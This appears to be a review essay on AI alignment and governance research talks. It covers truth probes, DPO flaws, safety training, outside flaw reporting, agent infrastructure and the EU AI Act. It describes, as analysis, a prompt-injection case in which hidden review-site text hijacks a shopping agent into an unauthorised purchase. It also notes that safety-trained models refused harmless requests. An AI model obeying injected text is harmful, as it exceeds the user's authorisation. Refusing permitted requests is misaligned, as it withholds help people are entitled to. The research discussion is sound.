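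Unfortunately, nearly every other feature passes the consistency test too. For example, a probe could react only to the length of a question, giving "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 for long questions, and the reverse for short ones. It would be perfectly consistent while ignoring whether the answer is true. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that arbitrary features pass the test. Which feature the method finds depends on what stands out most in the model's activity.

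Their experiments made something else stand out. In one, the probe was meant to detect whether a film review was positive, but the researchers added an unrelated opinion from a character called Alice. The method picked up Alice's opinion more strongly than the review's. In another, the task was to classify the topic of a text, and Alice was an anti-capitalist who answered wrongly whenever the topic was a company. About half of the probes learned to track Alice's answers instead of the correct ones.

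The researchers planted Alice, so these results don't measure how often the method goes wrong on ordinary text. But the method is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, where it would be very hard to notice that a probe had found the wrong feature. A capable model might represent what its users believe, and that feature would pass the consistency test as well as truth does. When they published the paper, Farquhar and colleagues polled themselves and put the chance that contrast-consistent search would not directly help with alignment at over 95%, and the chance for consistency-based methods more broadly at 70%.

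Varma suggested looking for differences between how a network represents truth and how it represents other features. He was already working on related tools. When Filan (2024) interviewed him for the podcast AXRP that April, he was the technical lead of DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler components.

Later work has pursued the same goal without finding a dependable method. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested existing techniques and some new combinations on data designed to challenge them in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, and none did reliably well. One problem is lopsided data. Contrast-consistent search adjusts the activity for "yes" and "no" to have the same average. Canavan and colleagues point out that this makes it hard for a probe to learn that the answer to most questions is "no".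 Another problem is questions too hard or vague for the model to answer, where a good method would report low confidence. The new combinations sometimes beat the older techniques, so the 70% estimate still looks about right.

### Technical tools for governance

Zhang, of Peking University, outlined a three-layer research plan in *Research Proposal* (2024), using the example of an imagined AI system called Bob that helps a chemistry laboratory. The bottom layer covers controlling Bob in real time and working out what its users want. The middle layer concerns whose goals Bob should serve when those of the laboratory and its members differ. The top layer uses simulations to study Bob's wider effects and how to regulate them. Zhang named fields that might supply the methods, such as game theory, but presented no algorithm or experiment.

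Bucknall, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had a catalogue of problems for other people to solve. His talk, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), previewed a paper of the same title by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), due out the following week. They define technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI", and describe three ways it can help:

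- It can identify where rules are needed. For example, researchers who follow progress in AI video can warn of deepfakes early.
- It can inform a choice between rules, such as whether developers should have to register their models or disclose facts about them.
- It can enhance the options by making a rule enforceable. If outsiders could test a model thoroughly without seeing inside it, regulators could rely more on independent audits.

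The paper sorts the open problems into a grid. The columns are targets, the parts of AI development and use that rules might apply to. The rows are capacities, the things that regulators, auditors or developers need to be able to do. Each cell below contains one of the paper's examples.

| | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Finding problematic data | Classifying what chips are doing | Reliable evaluations | Measuring effects on society |
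| Access | Letting outsiders study private datasets | Providing computing power to researchers | Letting outsiders study models | Sharing user logs safely |
| Verification | Checking what data a model learned from | Checking where chips are | Checking a model's properties | Recognising AI-generated content |
| Security | Preventing extraction of training data | Tamper-proof hardware | Preventing theft of models | Models that resist modification |

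Turning policy goals into technical requirements and monitoring the AI industry as a whole are two further capacities that apply to every column. Casper, a co-author, was working on the bottom right cell. Shayne Longpre later spoke in Singapore about access for outside testers. Bucknall warned against expecting technology to solve political problems. According to the paper, some of these tools could also do harm, since a system for monitoring chips could help a government spy on people who use them legitimately.

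Reuel and colleagues published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. On 19 July that year, Bucknall, Soder and colleagues (2025) held a *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* at ICML. ICML hosted a second workshop in Seoul on 10 July 2026, though the organisers, Soder and Wei, still thought the field lacked "a consistent, dedicated venue". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had six papers there, according to its *Summary* (2026). One of them, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), considers how governments could check compliance with an international agreement to restrict AI research.

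Bucknall's example of a cell was verification of data. If a law forbade training on certain medical records, a developer could show inspectors a dataset without those records and train the model on a different one. The inspectors would therefore also need evidence that the model was trained on the dataset they were shown.

One approach is to replay parts of the training. The developer logs which data went in at each stage and saves copies of the partly trained model, and an inspector repeats some of the steps to see whether the results match. Reuel and colleagues note that a 2023 protocol for proving which data went into a model can miss small additions of harmful data, doesn't work when the developer can't know all the data in advance, and requires the developer to reveal the data, the code and the model. Another approach is to test the finished model for signs that it has seen a particular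 document. This needs much less cooperation, but according to *Training Witnesses* (2026), such tests can usually establish only that a developer did use some data. For the medical records, the developer would have to prove that it did not use them, which is harder because the proof has to cover the whole training run.

Cryptography could deal with the secrecy problem. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer first commits cryptographically to the data and the model, so that neither can be swapped later, and then proves that the model was trained on that data. Auditors can then ask specific questions about the data without seeing it.

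The obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs require. In June 2026, *OVIG* (2026) still described proof systems as computationally demanding and hard to use for routine training of large models, and in September *Training Witnesses* noted that several existing methods work only on tiny networks. It proposes a record of each training step that takes less computation and can also prove that a developer left data out. In October, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) followed with what its title calls an efficient zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models. Even a perfect and efficient proof would only tie a model to a dataset, and inspectors would still have to find out whether the medical records were in it.

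## Singapore, April 2025: preference training, outside testing and infrastructure for agents

Misuse was the most common subject of the lightning talks in Singapore. *All Recordings* lists six of the 19 recorded talks under misuse and safeguards and four under evaluation. It lists two each under alignment foundations, governance, and society and values, and one each under interpretability, deception and security. These labels are only a rough guide, since the governance block had five talks but only Mark Brakel's and Robin Staes-Polet's are labelled governance.

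Several speakers on misuse discussed jailbreaks and reported that models can still be manipulated after safety training. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* also describes Furong Huang's method for adapting a model to a user's preferences without retraining it, Huiqi Deng's use of game theory to explain how networks reach decisions, and Pin-Yu Chen's argument that many safety problems are statistical hypothesis tests. At least two speakers worked at Asian universities: Aditya Gopalan at the Indian Institute of Science and Yinpeng Dong at Tsinghua University. FAR.AI doesn't list employers for most of the others, so it is unclear whether a larger share of speakers came from Asian institutions than in Vienna.

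### How preference training can reverse a preference

RLHF in its original form has two stages. First, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. They then use reinforcement learning to move the chatbot towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. In his Vienna talk, *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Gopalan (2024) had asked how robust this procedure is. He and his student published the work that October as a paper on uncertainty-aware RLHF (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024).

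His Singapore talk was about a popular shortcut. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning, only "a single, directly-differentiable loss on preference pairs", as RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* puts it. The derivation starts from an ideal model that can set the probability of every answer independently. For such a model, the second stage of RLHF has an exact solution: the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Turned around, this gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

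reward(y) = β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + a constant

Here π is the model after training and π₀ the model before it. The constant is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. Developers can therefore train the model directly on the comparisons, by minimising

−sum over pairs of log σ( β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)] )

where w is the answer people preferred, l is the one they rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts a difference in reward into the probability of preferring w.

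*Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* (Gopalan, 2025) points out that real models differ from the ideal model. A real model has billions of weights, but there are vastly more combinations of prompt and answer, so a change that makes one answer more likely also changes the probability of others. The model may therefore be unable to represent the rewards that people's choices reflect.

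His example has one prompt, three possible answers (A, B and C) and a model with a single adjustable number, θ. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, a later paper by Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), gives the details. The true rewards for A, B and C are 1, 2 and 0, and the model gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It can favour A over B or B over A, but it can't raise the probabilities of both relative to C.

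Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. People choose A about 73% of the time, since σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and DPO fits this by raising θ until βθ = 1. Raising θ also pushes B down, although nobody expressed a preference against B. If the comparisons are mostly between A and B, the same procedure works well. With β = 2, the results are:

| Comparisons | θ | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
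| Before training | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| Mostly A against C | 0.5 | 51% | 19% | 31% | 0.88 |
| Mostly A against B | −0.25 | 25% | 42% | 33% | 1.09 |

In the second row, training on honest preferences has made the best answer the least likely and left the model worse than before. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the analysis already assumes an unlimited amount. Two-stage RLHF would have raised the average reward even with this limited model, provided the reward model was accurate.

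The remedy, AuxDPO, adds an extra adjustable number to the implied reward of every answer in the training data. A penalty restricts these numbers to patterns that would not change the outcome of two-stage RLHF. In the example, A and B must get the same number. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) then split into (1.5, 1.5, 0), which the extra numbers account for, and (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the model can represent with θ = −0.25. B ranks first whichever comparison dominates the data. In the paper's numerical test, DPO lowered the average reward from 1 to 0.895, while AuxDPO raised it to 1.199.

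Gopalan and colleagues also tried AuxDPO on language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The model scored 25.4% before training. IPO and DPOP are other modifications of DPO.

| Training data | DPO (%) | IPO (%) | DPOP (%) | AuxDPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General preference data | 27.1 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 39.3 |
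| Questions from the same test | 46.6 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 52.0 |

With the general data, DPO made the model worse at law and history. Models trained with AuxDPO favoured the better of two given answers more often than those trained with DPO in all 12 comparisons, though IPO did better than AuxDPO in one.

These are good results for a small change to the loss, and *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* was an oral presentation at ICLR 2026. The results don't show how often DPO reverses a preference in a large model, because nobody knows the true rewards there. The theory covers only small departures from the starting model, and the language model experiments compare AuxDPO with DPO and related methods, but not with the two-stage RLHF that AuxDPO is meant to match.

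### Thinking before refusing

In *STAIR* (2025), Dong argued that safety training usually teaches a model to refuse automatically, which leaves it vulnerable to jailbreaks and can make it less useful. His method, also called STAIR, trains the model to reason about the risk before it answers, and uses DPO as one of its steps.

Developers first fine-tune the model on worked examples that analyse the request, identify any safety risk and then answer. The model then generates many possible lines of reasoning as a branching tree, with separate scores for safety and helpfulness. Developers use pairs of better and worse steps from the tree as preference data for DPO, and can repeat the cycle. They can also train a reward model on the same trees to select among several candidate answers while the model is in use, but this requires extra computation.

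Dong gave no figures in the talk but reported that STAIR made models much safer without reducing their general performance. With the extra computation, he said, its score on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to harmful requests, was comparable to that of Claude 3.5, then a leading commercial model. His group also applied the method to the Chinese open model DeepSeek-R1. The resulting RealSafe-R1 models were safer and still reasoned well but refused some harmless requests in conversation, the same side effect that Chen and colleagues found with latent adversarial training. The STAIR paper, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, was an oral presentation at ICML 2025.

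### Testing the recipe in simulated worlds

All of these methods leave open how to tell whether the training worked. Adam Kalai of OpenAI suggested testing the training process and not just the finished model. In *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (Kalai, 2025), the process is a program that people wrote. Researchers would run it in many simulated worlds, each with its own synthetic training data, simulated inhabitants and definition of failure. Failure could be as drastic as the AI killing everyone, since a simulation can safely run to the end.

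If a process has at least a 1% chance of failing in a randomly drawn world, the chance that it passes in 300 worlds in a row is at most 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 successes in a row would be decent evidence that the failure rate in worlds drawn the same way is below 1%.

Kalai acknowledged that the real world is not drawn that way. The guarantee is useful only if reality looks like a plausible sample from the simulations, and nobody knows how to make a simulated society rich enough for that. Each world also requires training a new model, and training 300 frontier models would cost far more than anyone's budget. Kalai had no paper on the idea, only a loosely related one from 2021. According to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, his lightning talk there later that year was on a different subject, a sampling method for safer generative AI.

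### When an outsider finds a flaw

Shayne Longpre, a PhD student at MIT, wanted more people to test the AI systems already in use. In *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025), he praised the companies' own testers but estimated that about a billion people were using these systems in dozens of languages, and no internal team has a doctor and a lawyer fluent in each. Invited testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute, add some coverage. Longpre's proposal was for people outside both groups, including users, journalists and independent researchers.

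A nurse might notice that a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug when asked in Tamil, and that two rival chatbots make the same mistake. According to Longpre, people in her position usually email one company, post about the flaw on social media before someone else does, or keep quiet because they don't know where to report it. Emailing one company leaves the other two chatbots unfixed. A public post may reach all three companies, but if the flaw is a jailbreak, it also reaches people who want to use it.

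She would have better options if she had found an ordinary security hole in the same company's software. Most large software companies promise not to take legal action against people who look for such holes in good faith. Platforms such as HackerOne pass reports on and help to sort them, and the finder may get paid. Google alone paid out $12 million in a year. Longpre and a group of experts from academia, security, industry and civil society wanted similar arrangements for AI flaws of every kind:

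- A standard form would ask for what a company needs to reproduce the flaw and judge its urgency.
- Legal protection would cover people who test in good faith.
- A shared route would take each report to everyone who can help. A jailbreak that works on several models would go to all their developers, and a report of poisoned training data would also go to the data's supplier.

He also wanted financial rewards. The group had worked out what a report should contain but had not yet built the system.

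There is little evidence of adoption since then. The clearest examples are still the bug bounties (rewards for reported flaws) that Longpre said OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to offer. It is unclear whether any company or legislature had adopted the shared route or the legal protection by late 2026. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) noted in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that several civil society groups collect reports of AI incidents, but that nothing commits companies or governments to respond. They also expect AI to make false reports easier to write in bulk, which could make real ones harder to find.

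A forum post, *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, objects more broadly that testing for dangerous abilities achieves little unless the law forbids companies from deploying systems that have them. This objection matters less for the nurse's report, because a company has its own reasons to correct a wrong dose, and more for flaws that are expensive to fix or would delay a release.

### Infrastructure for agents

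In *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI assumed that some flawed systems would be released anyway. He focused on AI agents, which take actions such as buying goods or making calls, and gave two reasons to expect misaligned ones: training may not carry over to situations that developers didn't foresee, and competition may tempt companies to release agents too early. An agent can do harm only by acting on something, so changing its surroundings is a second line of defence. A scam, for example, fails if the bank, the website and the victim all refuse to deal with the agent.

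Chan had discussed the idea at an earlier Alignment Workshop, in an interview for AXRP's *Alan Chan on Agent Infrastructure* (2024). In their paper, Chan and colleagues compare it to road safety, which involves traffic lights as well as driver training. They want systems outside the agent to establish who is behind it and what it is allowed to do, shape its dealings with others, and detect and repair harm. Some of these systems, such as ways for agents to make binding commitments, are meant to address the cooperation failures that Lewis Hammond had discussed in New Orleans.

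A disputed purchase shows how the parts might work together. Suppose Ana tells her shopping agent to buy a printer for at most $200. Hidden text on a review site hijacks the agent, which then tries to order a $900 printer from an honest shop.

The shop asks for an agent ID, which identifies Ana's particular copy of the agent, not just the product, and comes with a certificate of what she has authorised. If the shop's software checks the certificate, it rejects the order for exceeding the $200 limit. Ana's own software might also have caught the problem by pausing the agent and asking her to approve an unusual payment.

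If neither check happens, people can still use the ID to trace what happened. The shop doesn't need to know Ana's name, because a trusted intermediary can hold it and reveal it only for a good reason, such as a legal claim. An auditor examines the log and certifies that someone hijacked the agent, and the payment service reverses the charge. A report about the review site warns other people. Today's login tokens can do part of this, but a token for one shop can't link the agent's activity there to its activity elsewhere or to helper agents it created.

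The ID doesn't determine who should pay if the printer has already been shipped and opened, and Chan and colleagues leave that to the law. They also warn that easy refunds would give users and developers less reason to be careful, and suggest insurance with a deductible as a partial answer.

Communication between agents has advanced most visibly since the talk. Google introduced Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents, with several large companies as partners. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren cites the Linux Foundation's 2025 launch of a project to develop the protocol, along with Anthropic's earlier Model Context Protocol. But a common message format can't prove that a user authorised a purchase, or reverse one. Chan thought companies such as Cloudflare might enforce agent IDs by using their bot-blocking tools to turn away any agent without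 a valid one.

Enforcing IDs this way could also concentrate control, because if websites turn away agents without a recognised ID, whoever decides which IDs count can shut out competitors. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a dominant company could gain from making its system incompatible with others, and that a bad standard is hard to replace once everyone depends on it. Their example of such a standard is the protocol that directs internet traffic, which doesn't check whether a network has the route it advertises. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally brought it down worldwide, yet networks have been slow to adopt a version that lets them verify routes.

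Certificates can also be misleading. One firm sold privacy seals to websites, often without checking the sites, and a 2009 study found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. Linking agents to people could expose whistleblowers, and a leaked record of an agent's activity would show criminals whom to target and which websites to plant attacks on. Keeping names with an intermediary limits what each shop learns but creates a single store of names worth stealing. Chan and colleagues accept that some uses of agents should stay anonymous. That seems right, so a rule blocking every unidentified agent would go too far.

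### Agents under the EU AI Act

Staes-Polet, of the nonprofit The Future Society, asked what existing law requires of AI agents. The EU AI Act (2024) doesn't mention agents as a category. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025) describes an agent as a general-purpose model with additions such as access to tools, so two sets of rules can apply. Chapter V covers the company that supplies the model. Chapter III covers high-risk uses of the finished system, with duties for both the company that builds it and the organisation that uses it. Staes-Polet said it was an open question whether a given agent counts as high-risk. The talk previewed The Future Society's report *Ahead of the Curve*, which was published later in 2025 and is cited in ANITI's *Agentic AI a legal perspective* (2026).

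The European Commission has since taken much the same view. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the definitions of "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" are broad enough to cover agents. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also count towards classifying it as a systemic risk, which gives its developer more duties. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

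The timetable has changed since the talk. The EU Council gave final approval to amendments in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendments postponed the rules for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). Other high-risk rules now start on 2 August 2028. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026. An agent that phones customers must therefore already disclose that it is an AI, but the high-risk rules won't apply to one that screens job applicants until December 2027.

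Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real", a way for Brussels to gain time. The delay does at least give companies that build agents time to work out how to keep records. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* points out that this is harder for agents than for chatbots, because the important event is often an action rather than an answer. A transcript of Ana's conversation with her shopping agent, for instance, might not include the order for the $900 printer.
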